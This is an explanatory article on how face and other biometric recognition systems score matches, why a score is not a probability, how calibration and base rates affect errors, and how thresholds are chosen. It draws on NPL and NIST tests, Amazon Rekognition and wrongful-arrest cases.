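# Confidence thresholds in recognition systems, and when a person should decide instead

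## What does a recognition system return, and why is it never certain?

A recognition system compares an image or recording of an unknown person with stored records of known people, and returns a number for how alike they are. Police forces use such systems to identify faces recorded by shop cameras, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and phone makers to keep strangers out of phones. Faces get most of the attention, but similar software handles fingerprints, irises, voices and number plates.

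All of these systems measure resemblance. Identity is a conclusion someone draws from that resemblance, and someone must also decide beforehand how much is enough.

### One face search, step by step

Suppose a detective wants to identify someone in a still from a shop's camera. The still is the *probe*. The police also hold a *gallery*, a set of reference images of people already enrolled, mostly custody photographs. In Britain, a search like this can run on the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested that software with a gallery of about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

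The software first has to find a face in the picture, and sometimes it fails. NPL's testers stepped in for 28 probes whose results looked odd, for instance because the software had not found the eyes or because a small second face in the background had caused a false recognition. The testers could mark the eyes by hand and run the search again.

Next, a neural network turns the face into a *template*, a list of numbers. The network has learned from large collections of photographs which numbers help to tell people apart, and a single number rarely corresponds to a visible feature such as the width of a nose. Each company keeps its template format secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software from around the world, examined 203 prototype algorithms and found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. It saw no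 prospect of a common standard (NIST, 2019).

The software then compares the probe's template with every reference template, or with enough of them to find the closest. A common method is cosine similarity, which *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The software scales each list of numbers so that its squares add up to one, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result, called the *comparison score*, lies between −1 and 1, though many commercial products report it on a scale of their own. With templates of only two numbers, comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which means they are very similar, while comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, −0.6) gives 0. Real templates are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

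Finally, the software sorts the references by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a *candidate list*. An example from NIST lists four candidates: Pat 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602 and Zeke 0.707. How much of the list the detective sees depends on the maximum number of candidates and the *threshold*, the score a reference must reach to count as a possible match. With the same scores, a threshold of 2 keeps Pat and Bob on the list, a threshold of 3 keeps only Pat, and a threshold of 3.5 leaves the list empty. Pat ranks first because Pat's template is the nearest to the probe's among those enrolled, which can be true even if the person in the still was never enrolled.

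### Why the scores overlap

No two photographs of a person are the same, so their templates differ too, and the software cannot just look for an exact copy. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) lists poor light, bad focus, heavy compression, a turned head, an unusual expression and the passage of time as factors that lower the score when two photographs show the same person. Developers have trained their networks to ignore much of this variation, and some algorithms in that test could match a face in profile to a frontal mugshot.

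Ageing is harder to correct through training. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with pictures taken up to 18 years later. After 14 to 18 years, one Microsoft algorithm ranked the right person first in all but 1.6% of searches, but it missed 25.9% under a strict threshold. In roughly a quarter of those searches, therefore, the right face came first with a score below the threshold. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 2.7% under the same condition, so the miss rate depends heavily on the product.

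Different people can also score high. Twins are the obvious case. When NIST put one twin into a gallery and searched for the other, a typical algorithm very often gave a score above even a threshold that lets only one in a thousand searches for absent people go wrong. Siblings, parents and children, and unrelated lookalikes raise scores to a lesser degree. Grother and colleagues add some sillier causes, such as two people wearing similar glasses or having hair that falls across the face in the same way. NPL had one pair of identical twins among its volunteers. The software never took either for the other, yet their scores against each other fell within the range typical of two pictures of one person. (The testers then left the pair out when they counted false positives, which is reasonable for measuring ordinary performance but worth knowing if one happens to be a twin.)

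A plot of all the scores from a large test shows two hills. Pairs of images that show the same person, called *mated* pairs, form one towards the high end, and pairs that show different people, called *non-mated* pairs, form the other towards the low end. The peaks are well apart, but the slopes overlap. Old and blurred photographs extend the mated hill towards lower scores, and lookalikes extend the non-mated hill towards higher ones. A threshold is a vertical line on this plot. In Dai and colleagues' formal version, the area of the non-mated hill to the right of the line is the share of different-person comparisons wrongly accepted, and the area of the mated hill to the left is the share of same-person comparisons wrongly rejected. Because the slopes overlap, no position of the line makes both areas zero.

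The Cognitec test shows this. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned nobody when the person was absent from the gallery, but it missed about 8% of the people who were there. At 0.7, it found 99.8% of those present, but it also returned somebody in nearly a third of the searches for absent people. No threshold in between eliminated both errors.

In a test for the Home Office, an algorithm from the French company Idemia found everyone and returned no false positives across a whole range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. On those images, the scores for true and false matches evidently did not overlap. That is a real achievement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Grother and colleagues point out, zero errors are unusual in practice and occur only with small or pristine datasets. The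 Cognitec test used 401 volunteers, photographed in focus and mostly facing the camera. NIST used mugshots of more than 12 million people and found that, for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so weak that true and false matches became indistinguishable. Those algorithms date from 2018, and the figure has probably fallen since. NIST was still running the test in August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its latest results. Better software separates the scores for true and false matches further, but it still has to deal with twins, old photographs and bad cameras.

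The uncertainty arises because scores for two images of the same person overlap with scores for images of different people, so a single score in the overlap could belong to either group. Low scores are ambiguous too. NIST notes that developers do not build these algorithms to rule anyone out as a match, since a low score can come from two different people or from a poor picture of the same person.

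### Checking one person, or searching among many

The discussion so far has covered *identification*, in which the software compares one probe with many references. *Verification* is simpler and takes only one comparison. At an automatic border gate, for example, a camera photographs the traveller and the software compares that picture with the one in the passport. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate opens. Designers usually choose the threshold by looking at scores between different people and deciding what rate of wrong acceptances to allow. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) says that border systems are typically required to keep this rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. According to *Position* (2026), a paper mainly about software that estimates age, the best face systems reject fewer than 1% of genuine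 pairs when they wrongly accept one in ten thousand pairs of different people.

Identification splits again, depending on whether the operator can assume in advance that the person is in the gallery. On a cruise ship where every passenger has enrolled, anyone who walks up to the camera should be in the gallery, so the software only has to pick the nearest reference. Specialists call this a *closed-set* search. Police work is almost always *open-set*, because the person on the shop camera may never have been arrested. The software then has to decide whether the person is in the gallery at all and, if so, which reference is theirs. *ScoreShield* (2026) describes an open-set system as ending by declaring either the nearest reference or "no match". Searches from live street cameras are also open-set, because most passers-by are not in the gallery, which police call a *watchlist*.

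A search is *mated* if the person in the probe is in the gallery and *non-mated* if not. Testers know which kind they are running because they built the gallery, but a detective does not, which is the main reason to be careful with headline accuracy figures. With no threshold, the Cognitec software put the right reference first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches. But software that always returns its nearest candidates will also return them for people who are not in the gallery. According to NIST, every non-mated search with a fixed-length list and no threshold produces a false positive. Grother and colleagues complain that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches, in which everyone searched for is in the gallery.

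### Counting the errors

A small invented test helps distinguish the standard error rates. A gallery holds one image each of 1,000 people. The tester fixes a threshold and runs 100 mated searches, for people who are in the gallery, and 100 non-mated searches, for people who are not. In the mated searches, the software returns the right person 92 times and fails to do so 8 times. In the non-mated searches, it returns nobody 97 times and one wrong person each of the other 3 times.

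| Rate | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person | 92 of 100, or 92% |
| Missed matches | Mated searches that do not | 8 of 100, or 8% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Non-mated searches that return at least one candidate | 3 of 100, or 3% |
| False match rate | Comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold | 3 of 100,000, or 0.003% |

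In the last row, each non-mated search compares the probe with all 1,000 references, so 100 searches make 100,000 comparisons between different people, three of which were wrong. Those three errors are 3% of searches or 0.003% of comparisons, and the gap widens as more people enrol. Both figures are correct, but anyone who takes "a false match rate of 0.003%" for the chance that a search goes wrong underestimates that chance by a factor of 1,000 in this example.

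A search that returns five wrong people also counts the same toward FPIR as a search that returns one. Measuring FPIR requires searches for people known not to be in the database, so the figure comes from tests. Police cannot calculate it from their own records because nobody has labelled which searches had a correct match to find.

### Fingerprints, voices and number plates

Fingerprint software also extracts features, compares them and produces similarity scores, and testers report the same two kinds of error. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that an early entrant, Tech5, missed one in a thousand mated searches against 1.6 million images while keeping false positives at one in a thousand searches or fewer. Using several fingers together separates matches from non-matches even better. NIST found that face algorithms could not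 reach very low false positive rates without missing many more people, but added that this does not apply to searches with all ten fingers. Iris software conventionally measures *dis*similarity instead, as Grother and colleagues explain, so a low number means a likely match and a stricter search needs a lower threshold.

Voice systems turn a recording into a template much as face systems do with a picture, and a bad line or a heavy cold affects them as poor light affects face systems. Number plate software usually reads the characters first, gives the reading a confidence score, and then looks for the text in a list. Mud on the plate causes misses, and reading an 8 as a B can cause a false match. Even a perfect reading identifies only the plate, which may be on the wrong car.

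### A score is not yet a probability

The European Union's rights agency (FRA) states in its paper on police use of live face recognition, *Facial recognition technology* (2019), that "an algorithm never returns a definitive result, but only probabilities". The paper's example is an 80% likelihood that two images show the same person. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) quotes the sentence in its *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*.

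Most of these systems return a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct. Pat's 3.142 and the thresholds in the Idemia test, which ran from 3052 to 3981, cannot be probabilities because probabilities stop at 1. A cosine similarity of −0.2 cannot be one either, because probabilities are never negative. Converting a score into the chance that the match is correct takes more information and work, and may not be possible. The result is uncertain whatever units the software uses, because the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap. Cognitec's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 are the most likely to mislead, because they look like percentages. NPL warns that scores depend on the algorithm and that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so a threshold of 0.9 in one company's product may be stricter or laxer than 0.9 in another's.

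## Does a 99% score mean a 99% chance of a correct match?

No, a 99% score measures how closely two pictures resemble each other, on a scale the software's maker chose. The chance that the match is correct also depends on factors outside the two pictures, above all how likely the match was before anyone ran the software.

### Three numbers that sound alike

The first is the *comparison score*, which is on a different scale in each system. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) combines several programs that recognise people by the area around the eyes. Their scores first had to be converted into a common unit.

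The unit they used was based on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a score is if the two images show the same person than if they show different people. Suppose that in a large set of labelled pairs, 2% of the same-person pairs and 0.002% of the different-person pairs score about 0.7. A score of 0.7 then has a likelihood ratio of 2 ÷ 0.002 = 1,000. On the plot with two hills, this ratio is the height of the mated hill at 0.7 divided by the height of the non-mated hill there, if both hills are drawn with the same area. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the images show the same person, a ratio below 1 is evidence that they show different people, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way.

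A detective usually wants a third number, the *probability that the match is right*. Getting from the likelihood ratio to that probability takes Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%, because three cases in four go that way.

Suppose the person in the picture must be one of ten people who were in a locked building, all equally likely. The odds beforehand are 1 to 9 for each of them. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises those odds to 1,000 to 9, a probability of 99.1%. Now suppose the person could be any of a million adults in a city. The odds beforehand are 1 to 999,999, and the same ratio raises them to about 1 to 1,000, or 0.1%. The pictures, software and score are the same in both cases, but the city contains about 20 other people who would also score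 around 0.7, since 0.002% of a million is 20.

Reading a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as "1,000 to 1 that it's him" is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The city example shows how large the error can be.

### Why half the alerts can be wrong

Hardly anyone who walks past a live camera on a busy street is on the watchlist, so even a low rate of false alerts can make many of the alerts wrong. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the system finds 89% of listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 5,700 of the rest. If 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are listed, the system gives on average 0.89 × 20 = 17.8 true alerts and 99,980 ÷ 5,700 = 17.5 false ones, so about half the alerts are wrong.

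Half of the alerts are wrong, but the false alert rate is still under 0.02% because it measures the share of *unlisted passers-by* whom the system flags. A police force can truthfully quote that rate to someone who has just been wrongly flagged.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common listed people are in the crowd:

| Listed people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
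|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 17.5 | 9% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 178 | 17.5 | 91% |

The software, threshold and watchlist are the same in these rows. Bayes' rule gives the same answers. An alert is 0.89 ÷ (1/5,700), or about 5,070, times more probable for a listed person than for an unlisted one. With 20 listed people, the odds that a person is listed are 1 to 4,999 before an alert and about 1 to 1 after it. With 200, they are 1 to 499 before and about 10 to 1 after.

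The ratio of 5,070 describes an average alert, and some alerts are much better evidence than others. In the same test, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 only slightly lowered the share of listed people found, from 89.3% to 86.7%, while false alerts fell to 1 in 20,000. With 20 listed people in the crowd, alerts scoring 60 or more would be right about 78% of the time, and alerts scoring between 55 and 60 about 4% of the time. The 78% and 4% figures are rough because the test produced only seven false alerts at 55 and two at 60. Still, if an officer hears the same beep for a 56 and a 70, they can't tell from it which match is more likely to be correct.

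### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

The remedy is *calibration*. A system is calibrated if results it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time, results it gives 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone does not make a system informative. If the street camera attached "50%" to every alert in the middle row of the table, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help anyone tell one alert from another.

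Likelihood ratios can also be well or badly calibrated. Drawing on more than thirty years of casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Geradts (2026) writes in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that a ratio of 1,000 should mean the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show two different people. Geradts wants this to hold in the case before the court, not just on average.

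Forensic voice comparison has used such ratios for years, but it began badly. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this history. In 1944, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp of Bell Laboratories wrote a classified report on identifying enemy radio speakers from pictures of their speech. They proposed recording how common each speech feature was, because a similarity that many speakers share is weaker evidence than a rare one, and they hoped this would eventually support a table of probabilities. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta promoted a simpler method, in which an examiner mostly compared the pictures by eye, and reported that 99.65% of identifications were correct. His experiments were closed-set, meaning that the real speaker was always among the candidates. That may not be true in a criminal case, so the figure could not give the chance of a correct match there.

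The usual modern method is *logistic regression*. An analyst first collects pairs of images or recordings whose true status is known and runs them through the software. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes calibration software for speaker recognition, leaves this collection to the user. The analyst then fits a straight line:

logarithm of the likelihood ratio = α + β × score

The fitting procedure chooses the α and β that make the known labels most probable. With base-10 logarithms and invented values of α = −4 and β = 10, a score of 0.4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, a score of 0.5 gives 10, and a score of 0.7 gives 1,000. Forensic linguists use the same method on disputed texts. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) calls it relatively opaque because it fits the boundary between the two kinds of pair without modelling the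 distribution of scores for either kind.

The alternative is to model the score distributions for matching and non-matching pairs, then divide the height of the first curve by the height of the second at the observed score. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compared several ways of converting scores to likelihood ratios, using simulations for which the true ratios were known. It found logistic regression appropriate for scores that reflect both how similar two samples are and how typical they are of the population, which is roughly what Gray and Kopp wanted.

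Both methods have little or no data for extreme scores. The invented line gives a ratio of 100,000 for a score of 0.9, but a set with a few thousand different-person pairs may contain none that score that high, in which case the ratio is a guess. Geradts put upper and lower limits on the ratios for this reason.

Logistic regression can also produce a probability directly, but a "99%" produced this way can mislead because it includes the odds in the training set. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) calculates those odds as the number of training samples of one kind divided by the number of the other. If half the training pairs show the same person, the odds are 1 to 1, and an output of 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. When the odds beforehand are 1 to 4,999, as they were for the passers-by, the same ratio gives a probability of about 2%.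 The 99% was correct for the training set, but to use it anywhere else, someone has to replace the training odds with the ones that apply there.

### Why a conversion fails on other pictures

Changing the odds takes only simple arithmetic, but an error in the likelihood ratio is harder to notice. The ratio becomes wrong when the new pictures differ from those used for calibration. In the earlier example, 2% of same-person pairs and 0.002% of different-person pairs reached a score of 0.7. If the software gives strangers higher scores within some group of people, 0.01% of different-person pairs in that group might reach 0.7. The true ratio for that group would then be 200, but the software would still report 1,000. Blurred pictures cause a different error by lowering the scores of same-person pairs. A low score that would be good evidence against a match between two sharp photographs may be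 no evidence at all when the pictures are blurred.

Geradts measured the problem with 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. Eight recognition systems, one of them a commercial product used in forensic practice, compared their passport photographs with other pictures of them, including simulated security camera stills and video. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. But on stills and video, a single calibration for everybody gave ratios that were too high for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes.

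Geradts found that the image generator had made the faces in some groups look too alike. A second generator roughly halved the effect. Two collections of real faces still showed a difference in the same direction between Indian and white faces. The gap between the extreme groups was about sixfold to fifteenfold in one collection and around twofold in the other, which had clearer pictures. The direction is therefore fairly well established for those two groups, but testers have to measure the size again for each kind of picture. A single quality score for the whole test does not reveal the problem, because it averages over the groups.

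For Asian faces, studies disagree even on the direction of the error. Geradts found that the ratios for these faces were slightly too low on the collection with the clearer pictures. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) used the same collection with an older recognition network and found that a standard conversion overestimated the probability of a match between Asian faces. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a correction made for someone else's software will work for its own.

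Calibrating each group separately requires the analyst to know and verify the suspect's group, and it did not improve overall quality in Geradts's test. Brown and Russell's method doesn't use group labels. It uses where a pair of faces lies among all the templates, as well as how close together the two are, because the same cosine similarity can correspond to different probabilities in different places. On one benchmark, with a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a thousand different-person pairs, a simple version raised the share of same-person pairs recognised from 61.7% to 63.7%. A neural-network version lowered it to 60.7%, and on a smaller benchmark from 62.9% to 44.7%. A more flexible conversion can more easily fit chance patterns in its training set.

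Some conversions also work on a different set of images. Geradts calibrated the commercial system on the generated camera stills and tried the result on real surveillance pictures of 130 people. When the scores were first adjusted by comparing each face with 600 generated strangers, the errors were almost as small as with a calibration made from the real pictures. Without the adjustment, the ratios were too cautious. With a different adjustment that used only the closest strangers, 4% to 7% of different-person pairs received a ratio above 1, which wrongly supports a match. Geradts chose the successful combination after trying several, and says that it needs confirming on other cameras. The 130 people were also mostly Croatian, so the trial provides little evidence about other groups.

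Even on familiar pictures, the ratio depends on who the "other person" might be. Calibration sets mostly contain ordinary strangers, but a search through a large gallery picks out the strangers who look most like the probe. In Geradts's test, 7% to 9% of lookalike pairs received a ratio above 100. A ratio calibrated on randomly chosen pairs is therefore too high for a candidate found by a search, unless the calculation accounts for the search.

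### How police and judges have read percentages

In December 2023, a sergeant in Jacksonville, Florida, told an investigator that a face search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to a man called Robert Dillon. The investigator put the phrase into a warrant application, and a judge signed the warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing on Dillon's behalf, gives these details in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores. If the next candidate had scored 92%, the investigator might have found 93% less convincing.

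Bayes' rule also applies to the evidence against a match. The manager of the restaurant where the crime took place had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. That combination is far less probable if Dillon was the man described than if he was not, so its likelihood ratio is well below 1 and lowers the odds of a correct match. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

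In September 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a 100% match between Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, and a man the casino had banned. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes body camera footage in which the arresting officer allowed that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger running around", but cited the 100% match and argued that the software, the pictures and even Killinger's driving licence photograph all pointed to one man. This argument counts the same resemblance several times. The software had picked Killinger because his face resembled the banned man's, so his licence photograph was likely to resemble it too. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds information that the others do not. Fingerprints later proved Killinger's identity.

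Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* argues that no algorithm can match anyone with 100% certainty. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why, since a match that was uncertain beforehand could become certain only if the likelihood ratio were infinite.

Some officials are much more cautious. Jacksonville's own sheriff had said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, the grounds American police need for an arrest, according to News From The States. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs a face database used by police across Florida, also replied to Dillon's suit that a match alone is not enough. In Cleveland, a trial judge compared a match to an anonymous tip, according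 to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. These are sensible limits on the use of a match, but an officer looking at "93%" still can't tell whether it is strong or weak evidence, because that requires a likelihood ratio measured on similar pictures.

### Sorting without probabilities

Raw scores are enough for many searches because they are needed only for sorting. An operator checking search results from Britain's Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records according to the parliamentary research office POST, needs to know which faces to look at first. Brown and Russell point out that calibration leaves the order unchanged if it converts every score by one rule that always gives a higher score a higher probability. If Pat ranks above Bob before calibration, Pat still ranks above Bob afterwards, so calibration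 doesn't help the operator decide whom to check first.

The reply works best within a single search, where every candidate is compared with the same probe. It is weaker when a control room has to rank alerts from several cameras, because a 0.7 from a dark alley and a 0.7 from a well-lit entrance can have different likelihood ratios. Even within one search, the same score can mean different things for different faces, so Brown and Russell's method can change the order of the candidates.

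Ranking also leaves the choice among the candidates to a person. The ACLU of Florida notes that NIST's tests count a search as successful if the right face is anywhere among the results returned, while police may receive hundreds of results and choose the wrong one. Even a perfectly ordered list doesn't show whether its first candidate has a 5% or a 95% chance of being the right person. Police can decide whose photograph to examine first without knowing that chance, but it matters a good deal when they decide whom to arrest.

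## What is gained and lost when the threshold is moved, and who chooses it?

Raising the threshold removes wrong people from the results along with some right ones, and lowering it brings both back. Someone has to decide how many missed matches are worth accepting to avoid one false match. Software can't determine that number, because it depends on how each mistake affects people. Amazon and Britain's police chiefs have both made this decision for others, and both soon changed it.

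### Five settings of the same software

The most useful public figures come from NPL's test of the Cognitec software on the Police National Database. The testers filled the gallery with about 180,000 police custody photographs and added one custody-style picture of each of 401 volunteers. They used the other 3,513 pictures of the volunteers, which included selfies and phone photographs, as probes for mated searches. For non-mated searches, they removed the volunteer's own reference picture from the gallery and searched again. This meant they could also use the 401 reference pictures as probes, for a total of 3,914 non-mated searches.

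NPL gives the results at five thresholds:

| Threshold | People found when present (TPIR) | People missed when present | Searches for absent people that return somebody (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is well worth it, because the software finds another 5.5% of the people who are present and wrongly returns somebody in only 0.2% of the searches for people who are absent. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 is not worth it by almost any standard, because it finds another 0.3% of those present and adds false results to nearly a fifth of the searches for absent people.

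Specialists usually plot such figures as an *error trade-off curve*, with the share of missed matches on one axis and the FPIR on the other. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. Sliding the vertical line across the plot with two hills and recording the two error areas at each position produces the same curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. The police need better software or better pictures to get a curve closer to the corner where both errors are zero.

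NPL suggests its curve could help someone choose a threshold, but only for pictures like those in the test. Scores shift when stills are blurred, so the police might have to tune the threshold again.

The police have not published their own setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting the police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. In NPL's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that, which suggests the police setting is in that range. The summary does not give the false positive rate for the same setting, although this figure varies most. It could be about 3% if the police use 0.80 or 33% if they use 0.70, and it would be 100% with no threshold.

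### Putting a price on each error

A simple formula shows how the best threshold depends on the harm each error does:

expected cost per search = π × (1 − TPIR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPIR × C_false

Here π is the share of searches that are mated, C_miss is the harm done when the software misses someone who is in the gallery, and C_false is the harm done when it returns a match for someone who is not. The first term is the chance of a miss times the harm it does, and the second is the chance of a false positive times the harm it does.

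Suppose half of all searches are mated (π = 0.5), so that out of 1,000 searches, 500 are for people in the gallery and 500 are for people outside it. At a threshold of 0.90, the software misses 8.1% of the 500 people in the gallery, or 40.5, and returns no false matches. At 0.85, it misses 13 and returns one false match in the other 500 searches. The table below adds up the harm under three views of how harmful each error is, counting the less harmful error as 1.

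| Threshold | Misses | False positives | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a false match is 100 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 | **40.5** | 810 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 1 | **14** | 113 | 261 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 1,355 | **113.5** |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 65.5 | 68 | 6,552.5 | 115.5 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 163 | 164 | 16,301 | 183 |

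If a false match and a miss are equally bad, a threshold of 0.85 does the least harm overall. If a false match is 100 times as bad as a miss, because it might put an innocent person in a cell, 0.90 does the least harm. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false match, because the person in the picture may attack someone else, 0.80 is best, but the difference from 0.75 is too small to be sure of. NPL gives the 2.7% in its table a standard error of half a percentage point, and if the true figure were 3.2%, 0.75 would be better.

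The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the judgement about harm that a threshold implies. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 avoids 1.5 misses per 1,000 searches and adds 97.5 false positives, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 65 times as bad as a false positive. A police force that chooses 0.70 therefore acts as if it believed that, even if the person who set the threshold regarded it as a technical setting. A force that chooses 0.90 over 0.85 accepts 27.5 more misses to avoid one false positive. Either choice might be defensible, but neither follows from the test results alone, because each also depends on how harmful the two kinds of error are.

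The best threshold also depends on the share of mated searches, which are searches for somebody who is in the gallery. If that share is one in ten, choosing 0.70 over 0.75 makes sense only if a miss is at least 585 times as bad as a false match. If it is nine in ten and the two errors are equally bad, 0.80 is a better threshold than 0.85. The police can't look up this share in their own records.

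The formula leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make low thresholds look better than they are. It doesn't count how many wrong people a search returns. NPL let each search return up to 200 candidates, and the average number of wrong ones rises as the threshold falls. A mated search that returns the right person and six others counts as a success, even though an officer could pick one of the six.

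The true false-positive rate at 0.90 may be above zero, even though the test found no false positives in 3,914 searches. If it were exactly zero, a false match could be a million times as bad as a miss without adding to the expected harm at that threshold. Yet a test of this size would find no false positives about one time in twenty even if the true rate were one in 1,300 searches, and more often when all the probes show the same 401 people. The Home Office puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month, so an error that never appeared in the test could easily occur in a month of police work.

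The formula also adds together harms that fall on different people. A miss hurts the victim who gets no answer, or the next victim. NPL points out that a false match affects somebody whose custody photograph is in the gallery, and who may have had nothing to do with the crime, rather than the unknown person in the picture. False matches also fall more heavily on some demographic groups than on others.

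The size of C_false depends on what officers do with a result. A false match wastes a minute if a trained reviewer checks the face and discards it, but it does far more harm if the reviewer agrees with the software and a detective makes an arrest. People who argue about thresholds often assume different things will happen after a match, which explains much of the two disputes that follow.

### Amazon's advice: 80%, 95%, then 99%

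In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon offered to the public and was marketing to police. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with photographs of every member of the US Congress. The test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The software matched 28 members with arrest photographs of other people, according to the ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

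Congress has 535 members, so about 5% of the searches went wrong, or roughly one comparison in 480,000.

An Amazon spokesperson replied the same day that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company guided police to use at least 95%, as Gizmodo later quoted. The next day, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells Rekognition, recommended 99%. The extracts in Wood (2018), *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, still describe the 80% default as good for a broad range of general uses. Amazon had also repeated the Congress test at 99% with a gallery of 850,000 faces and found no false matches. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Wood's conclusion that the result shows the importance of picking an appropriate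 confidence level.

Amazon had a point. The ACLU's 28 errors describe one setting, and Wood's finding of no false matches against a gallery 34 times as large is good evidence that a stricter setting would have prevented most or all of them. But Wood's result doesn't cover missed matches, and software that never returned anybody would also have produced no false matches. In NPL's table, a setting that produced no false matches missed 8% of the people who were there.

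The only hint that correct matches are lost at a 99% threshold came from a slide by the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition. The office's presentation, which the ACLU obtained through a public records request, included a correct match with a score of 96.03%. Gizmodo noticed that a 99% threshold would have rejected it. One example shows that such losses can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate a miss rate.

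The ACLU made two replies, one of them about the default. Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU's Northern California branch, said that Rekognition started every customer at 80% without asking what the customer wanted it for. The ACLU showed, with a picture of the page, that Amazon's own website gave 80% as the setting for verifying a user by face. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that a 2017 blog post on searching arrest photographs, written jointly by Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office, used 85%. Amazon had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours of the test.

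This criticism is strong because a customer who changes nothing still has a threshold, and here Amazon chose it. If 80% was wrong for identifying people, Amazon, which sold the service to police, could have asked about the purpose first, or at least not printed 80% next to a face.

Snow's other reply was that "changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger" and might even make it worse. The danger Snow meant was that police could follow protesters, immigrants or the residents of a whole city. Correct matches cause that harm, and the cost formula has no term for them. More accurate software will not reassure anyone who thinks the police should not be identifying protesters at all. The objection supports the moratorium that the ACLU wanted, but it doesn't help someone who has already decided to run a search and needs to choose a threshold.

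Police practice had little to do with the argument. In early 2019, a spokesperson for Washington County, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo: "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The system returned the five nearest faces no matter how low their scores were. If the five faces belong to five different people, at least four are wrong. Business Insider, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that deputies weren't shown the scores. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in a year, and that police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

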